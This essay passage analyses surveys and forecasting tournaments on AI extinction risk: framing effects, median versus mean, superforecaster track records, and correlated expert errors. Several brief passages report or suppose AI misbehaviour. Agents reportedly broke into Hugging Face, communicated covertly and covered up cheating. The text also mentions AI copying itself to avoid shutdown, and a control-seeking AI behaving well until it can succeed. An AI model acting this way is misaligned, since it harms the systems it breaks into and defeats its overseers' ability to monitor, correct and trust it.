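Oddly, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Chance may explain part of the gap between 47% and 51%, and that small gap doubled the median because people tend to answer in round numbers. But the control question also had the higher median in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

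A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a difference in wording that should not matter. The largest in this series concerns when machines will overtake people. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2024 round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2042 but for all occupations only by 2098, 56 years later. In 2023 the gap had been 69 years.

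AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs and which job machines would take over last. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to name a later date.

Forecasts depend even on whether respondents are asked for a probability or a number of years. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. Someone with a settled forecast would give the same answer to both questions. For high-level machine intelligence, however, those asked for probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, and those asked for years put it 17 years away.

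Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect on estimates of extinction. They asked two groups of college graduates about the risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. If AI researchers are as easy to influence, their 5% estimate might be almost worthless as evidence of the risk.

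AI Impacts has three replies to this objection. First, a researcher who means 0.0001% but thinks the answer should be a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Second, many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to express tiny numbers. Third, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably met other examples of unlikely events, gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. These are good reasons to doubt that the typical researcher privately believes in a one-in-a-million risk, but they give less support for treating 5% as a precise opinion, because nobody has tried the lightning examples on AI researchers.

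The two-world model shows how much this weakens the survey as evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks a median of at least 5% would be 70% likely in the high-risk world. If researchers' answers followed the truth closely, such a median might be only 10% likely in the low-risk world, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7. But people who have hardly thought about the question may well answer 5% in the low-risk world too. If the assessor therefore raises the 10% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.75, and the survey raises the assessor's estimate of the overall risk only from 3.5% to 5.3%.

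Some surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement rather than asking for a probability. Grace and colleagues note that in 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. One person may call a 2% chance plausible while another reserves the word for anything above 30%, so these percentages don't establish how high the respondents think the risk is.

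### Objections from critics

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the views of people who already expect AI to be catastrophic. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts.

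The question about long-run effects does assume that such machines will exist, but this assumption doesn't explain the results. The three direct questions mention only future AI advances, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0%. The median answers to these three questions were still at least as high as for the long-run question.

The worry that a survey can itself prompt people to think about extinction is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That order makes the survey less one-sided, but it can't show what people would have said if nobody had raised extinction.

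Dietterich's refusal is also an example of non-response bias. If many sceptics read the questions and left, the remaining respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome, including them would have lowered the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and put the median just below 5%. That is an extreme assumption, since many of the 492 must have just been busy, and they could see only the first three pages before the survey required an answer. But the calculation leaves out the much larger number of people who never opened the survey.

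Other critics point to the funders of the 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. Scientific American discusses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. The movement's critics think this focus distracts people from present harms such as discrimination.

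Grace replies that she has little reason to please funders, because money for this work has been easy to find. She also finds it odd to suppose that the organisers would spend about $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias, then introduce bias on purpose. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of manipulation, but a funder can still affect public debate without changing anyone's responses, by paying for a survey about extinction instead of one about discrimination.

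Another objection is that AI researchers have no valid way to forecast such events. AI Impacts largely accepts this and treats the numbers as rough guesses. It thinks they are useful mainly because many people used to claim that nobody who works on AI was worried. The survey can refute that claim even if a good deal of bias remains.

### Three per cent and ten per cent

A much larger survey seems to contradict these findings. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and about 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio.

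AI Impacts thinks its own methods are better than UCL's. Only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded, compared with 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 round. UCL also does not appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and it apparently excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts' criticism of the exclusions is less persuasive now that it has removed 23% of the responses in its own 2024 round, although it had a clear reason for doing so.

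But the results would be compatible even if both surveys were perfect. For example, 100 researchers might all believe there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or disempowerment, and a 95% chance that it will flood the internet with false information within a few years. If an interviewer asked them how likely extinction or disempowerment is, the median answer would be 10%. If another interviewer asked the same researchers what concerns them most, 97 might say false information and three might say extinction.

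AI Impacts' respondents had the same priorities. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about a powerful AI having the wrong goals and 43% about a powerful AI causing a catastrophe. A headline saying that only 3% of AI researchers think extinction is a real possibility would badly misread the UCL survey.

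The 3% is still some evidence of how seriously researchers take their own numbers. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which is worse than almost anything else a researcher could name. Some researchers may leave this risk out because they think it is far in the future, or because their 10% is mostly about disempowerment rather than death. Others probably give a number when someone asks for one and otherwise never think about it. In 2023, AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", even though the median researcher in the same survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more.

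### Means, medians and quartiles

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. Suppose ten researchers give 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 85%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, both the same as in the 2023 survey. If the highest answer were 35% instead of 85%, the mean would fall to 11.2%, but the median would stay at 5%.

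Estimates of the probability of unlikely events usually have this shape, because they can't go below zero but can go up to 100%. Kauk notes that the researchers' answers to the 2023 question covered the whole range. The median therefore describes the typical researcher better, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. A journalist can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them, so a good report gives both.

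Quartiles, which divide the ranked answers into four equal groups, show how much respondents disagreed, which a single summary figure cannot. In 2024, AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to its three direct questions. Of these respondents, 49% gave less than 10%, 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more, so the top quartile began at about 25%. "AI researchers think the risk is 10%" is therefore a poor description of the group's opinions.

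Medians can also exaggerate change. Between 2023 and 2024 the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people choose round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10% and few fall in between. Across the three direct questions, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and that small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Researchers became somewhat more worried, but the typical researcher's worry probably did not double.

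A median can also stay the same while the answers behind it change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median chance given to an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, and it was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. By this measure, researchers became less worried during the same period, even as they brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years. When Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the same question in 2019, the median was 2%.

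Forecasts of dates need more processing. AI Impacts asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fits a smooth curve to them, and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends showing the middle half of the individual curves and combining the questions about tasks and occupations. A single average date for all tasks hides both the disagreement between researchers and the effect of the wording.

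### Catastrophes far smaller than extinction

The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues used a different method, the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each of 18 risks, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if the world carries on as it is.

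The MIT study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses is far lower than the one behind the AI Impacts median. Comparing the MIT study's result with that median therefore doesn't show that experts now expect within five years what they used to expect at some point in the future. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive, and $100 billion is about $12 per person. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the study, though it would be far less severe than extinction.

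It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. A single disaster could involve dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which are three separate categories. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. With overlap, it could be much lower.

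The method also affects how strong the agreement is as evidence. Experts who see the group's answers can correct misunderstandings, but they may also move towards the majority just because it is the majority, so their final answers are less independent than 272 separate opinions would be. Some participants nominated themselves, which makes the panel more like the Harvard audience than AI Impacts' list of authors. The study is useful for deciding which risks to work on first, but it doesn't estimate the chance of extinction.

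The main surveys differ in who answered and what they were asked about at least as much as in their results.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 352 authors at AI conferences | Chance of an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019, from Grace and colleagues | 524 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Same as in 2016 | Median 2% |
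| AI Impacts 2022, from Grace and colleagues | 738 authors, of whom 559 answered this question | Same as in 2016 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts 2023, from Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts 2024, from Portfolio | 1,580 authors; not all answered this question | Same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
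| UCL, from Portfolio | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Main concern about AI, in their own words | About 3% named existential risk |
| MIT Delphi study, from Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, some self-nominated | Chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, for each of 24 risks | More than 10% for 18 risks |
| Harvard event, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Members of the audience | Version of the AI Impacts 2023 question, with ranges to choose from | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

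## Checking forecasters' track records

Few researchers who answer surveys about extinction have any record as forecasters. Superforecasters do, because they have put probabilities on many elections, wars and prices and then seen what happened. An outsider who can't judge the arguments about AI might reasonably follow people with good records, if skill at forecasting next year's events carries over to catastrophes decades away.

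### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two people forecast rain for tomorrow, and it rains:

- The one who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The one who said 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

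Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. A single forecast is little evidence of skill, so judges average the scores over many questions. They also look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about eight times in ten.

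These checks don't work for forecasts of extinction. If humanity dies out before 2100, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If humanity survives, the scores will come too late for anyone deciding what to do about AI now, and they will hardly distinguish one forecaster from another. A forecast of 3% would score 0.0009, and one of 0.38% would score about 0.00001. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast would be 99.62% over 97%, or about 1.03.

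### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As it explained in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it wanted to compare two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future. The groups were 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and 80 superforecasters. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them.

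The organisers offered prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For distant events they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting how other forecasters will answer. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can score, but forecasters who share a mistake can still score well.

Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median AI expert gave about 3%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

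Both numbers reflect influences other than knowledge and skill. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts had probably heard more from people who were already worried. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and this may have pulled answers towards that figure. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One superforecaster recalled that many colleagues dismissed recent progress in AI as another round of hype and could not be persuaded to look closely. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

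The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why the two sides still disagreed

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why the argument had made no progress. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts, so that group does not represent AI experts in general. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

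The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so some of the drop had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

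Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

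Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking. But they disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

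The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

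Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

The sceptics' assumption that the future will resemble the past is part of what makes superforecasters good at ordinary questions. They start with how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the case at hand, which works well as long as that assumption holds. The two groups disagree about whether it will hold once AI is more capable than people, so the superforecasters' record can't settle the matter.

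### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about what AI systems could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
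|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were less accurate. Treated as a yes-or-no question, the Olympiad forecast gives Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

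How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results in the table were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities multiply to about 0.2% and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%, a ratio of roughly 65. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only between 2 and 4, as it is in each row.

Forecasting researchers disagree about why forecasters have missed on AI since 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Some regard the misses as one large correlated error and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that forecasting from past frequencies fails for AI, and that reasoning from big ideas, which usually does worse, does better here. The misses have continued. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one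 of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and Astral Codex Ten counts this as a miss. Each new miss in the same direction makes a single piece of bad luck a less convincing explanation.

Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The clean-energy questions help to explain why. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about energy.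 The same pattern would appear if experts were simply enthusiastic about their own subjects.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the second rule.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of catastrophe than the least accurate quarter. This is only weak evidence that skill at short-range forecasting doesn't carry over to long-range forecasting, because there were only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen. But it does mean that no one can currently cite the best forecasters to support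 either a high or a low estimate.

Forecasts from outside the tournament give another reason for caution. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, together estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. When Samotsvety (2024) published forecasts of smaller disasters that might precede an existential one, one member wrote of swinging between 0.2% and 20%. That hundredfold range is far wider than the gap between the tournament's two groups.

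An assessor who uses the two-world model can allow for this doubt. If superforecasters' skill transfers, they might be 40% likely to give a figure as low as 0.38% in the high-risk world and 80% likely in the low-risk world. The likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and the overall risk would fall from 3.5% to 2.1%. If they instead give low figures to anything unprecedented, the chance is 80% in both worlds and the risk stays at 3.5%. An assessor who finds these two explanations equally likely gets a ratio of 0.75 and a risk of 2.8%.

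### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's organisers have since set up a panel to build longer track records on AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The panel is due to run for three years, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Some forecasts are easy to check, such as the median expert's forecast that AI will use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030.

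In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. In the institute's slow scenario, AI only assists human workers by 2030, and in its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
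|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thinks AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The panel seems to have the same weakness as the tournament. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The experts have revised their views only slightly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers on a scale of technological importance where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among experts who answered both the first and eighth waves, the average level they expected AI to reach rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

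Readers also need to check what the panel was asked. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after a critic noticed that one question asked people to predict how others would later judge AI progress rather than to forecast the progress itself.

### Would faster progress mean more danger?

We can infer that people who keep underestimating AI also underestimate the chance that it causes a catastrophe, but only to the extent that their estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast AI improves.

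The panel's estimates do depend on how fast AI progresses. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall risk of 5% by 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, because 0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%. An expert who decided from the benchmark results that rapid progress was 75% likely would raise the overall risk to 8%. This is only a rough guide, since medians don't combine exactly this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level ability by 2070. It rose more than fourfold, to about 1%.

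So the missed benchmarks are a reason to raise such estimates severalfold, but they don't come close to justifying the concerned group's 20%. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Even if all of their 0.12% depended on its arrival, becoming certain of it would raise their estimate only to 0.13%. But faster progress could also bring the risk forward. They expected AI to become the main force in the world only in 2450, and if that happened in 2060 instead, some of the risk they had spread over a thousand years would fall in this century.

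The participants did not expect progress on most AI abilities to change their minds much. A gold-medal performance in mathematics shows what a system can do, but not what it would try to do or whether people could stop it. Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which is closer to that kind of evidence. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that the agents secretly communicated through message boards and covered up their cheating. It says there is little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but that language models can do terrible damage without volition.

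### Forecasting smaller harms

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which uses AI models to forecast disasters of many sizes. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation every week. The institute publishes the median of four models' forecasts. At the launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

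The models' first estimates of the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 estimates are two to three times the human experts' figures. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

AIRO also covers events that people could observe within a few years, such as AI incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage, because we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. Suppose forecasters gave a 30% chance each year to an AI incident that kills at least 1,000 people, and ten years passed without one. If their forecast were right, the probability of that would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so they would almost certainly have been too pessimistic. If they had said 10% a year, the probability would be 35%, and ten years without an incident would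 be only weak evidence against their forecast.

A good record of forecasting small disasters is useful evidence of skill at forecasting large ones only if both have the same causes. The panel's forecasters expected major AI incidents to come most often from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Someone could predict those perfectly and know nothing about whether an AI system would try to take control. AIRO's separate forecasts of incidents caused by misaligned AI are more relevant, but a system seeking control might behave well until it could succeed, so years without incidents could be falsely reassuring.

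The AI forecasters' reliability is also open to some doubt. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability, but Astral Codex Ten points out that such tests have to use short-range questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. About a year before the ForecastBench result, the institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. AIRO relies on such questions to estimate how the risk changes with AI progress. For example, its models' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 if capabilities improve faster over six months than the models expect. Agreement between the models' estimates and published human ones would only weakly confirm either, as with the language models in Kauk's study.

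### The case against any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. They republished the paper with a new preface in 2026, when they judged the latest estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

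An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can use a reliable model of how something works in place of past cases, as they use physics to forecast asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a comparable model of AI and the society that would have to respond to it.

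A forecaster with neither can offer a personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has shown skill at similar questions. Short-range records can't show this for very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster had given a 1% chance to each of the events in the tournament's 38 resolved questions, and none of them happened. That result would have a 68% chance if the true probability of each event was 1%, and a 96% chance if it was 0.1%, so the record would barely help distinguish accurate forecasts from ones that were ten times too high.

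They do not accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan himself advises the institute's expert panel and co-wrote its 2025 paper. They worry that a number looks like the result of a tested method when it is closer to a guess. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and it should give them a reason beyond a forecaster's intuition. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly urges people to examine the actual paths to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the figures.

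### Deciding without a reliable number

Whether governments act on AI or leave it alone, they are treating the risk as if it had some rough size. Suppose a rule would cost $200 billion and reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values the loss from such a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because 0.2% × 1/10 × $1,000 trillion = $200 billion. A minister who rejects the rule because nobody can know the probability is still acting as though it were below 0.2%. Other people could challenge that estimate if the minister stated it.

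Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves when they point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Governments are right not to worry, but only because an invasion seems extremely unlikely, and nobody has a reference class or a tested theory to support that judgement either.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it. They recommend that governments prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible and would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan in the same way. This approach avoids false precision, but deciding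 which scenarios are plausible still requires a rough estimate of probability.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that a government can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would reduce the risk. This weakens simple calculations like the minister's, because the claim that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the estimate of the risk itself.

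Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can show 2% to be a better estimate than 6%, and neither figure alone is an adequate reason for a government to impose a burdensome restriction. But their argument undermines low estimates as much as high ones, so it doesn't support treating the risk as negligible. The reply shows that decision-makers can't avoid some rough estimate, though not that any forecaster's number is right.

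How much this matters depends on the cost of the measure. At a threshold of 0.2%, the sceptics in the 2023 study, who put the risk at 0.12%, would reject the rule, while the concerned group, who put it at 20%, would accept it. No existing track record shows which group is right. If the rule cost $2 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.002% and both groups would accept it. Some of the sceptics made a similar point. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

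## Combining opinions that are not independent

The 2024 AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents, but a sample that large doesn't by itself make the result reliable. The respondents' individual mistakes would largely cancel out if they had all reached their opinions separately. But researchers who have read the same essays and seen the same experiments may make the same mistakes, and surveying more of them doesn't cancel those out.

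### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known reason to trust large groups is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each member has the same probability p, above 50%, of choosing the right answer. The votes are also independent, which means that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If p is 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

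Both conditions can fail for AI risk. Nobody knows whether a typical expert is more likely to be right than wrong, and if each had a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 independent experts would be right only 2% of the time. Failures of independence are easier to overlook. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes simulated panels of 14 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying causes of their errors, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66. An outsider who sees only that the panel is unanimous can't tell how correlated its errors are.

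Correlation also limits how reliable a majority can become. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate of an unlimited number of voters:

error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the causes of the voters' errors, and Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If p is 60% and ρ is 0.1, even an infinite group is right only 79% of the time, about as often as 15 independent voters. If ρ is 0.3, it is right 68% of the time, about as often as five independent voters.

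### The effective number of opinions

Experts who estimate a probability are not voting yes or no, but a similar limit applies to the average of their estimates. Suppose n experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r with one another. The effective number of opinions is how many independent experts would give an equally accurate average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

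The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure the typical size of errors. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. The average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 1,580 respondents | Most that any number of respondents could reach |
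|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The last column follows from dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does, to get 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, so the effective number approaches 1/r. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains the same limit by splitting the error of the average into two parts. Adding experts reduces the part that comes from individual mistakes, but not the part that comes from shared mistakes.

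Researchers have measured the effect of correlated errors using questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test in which nine language models judged 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

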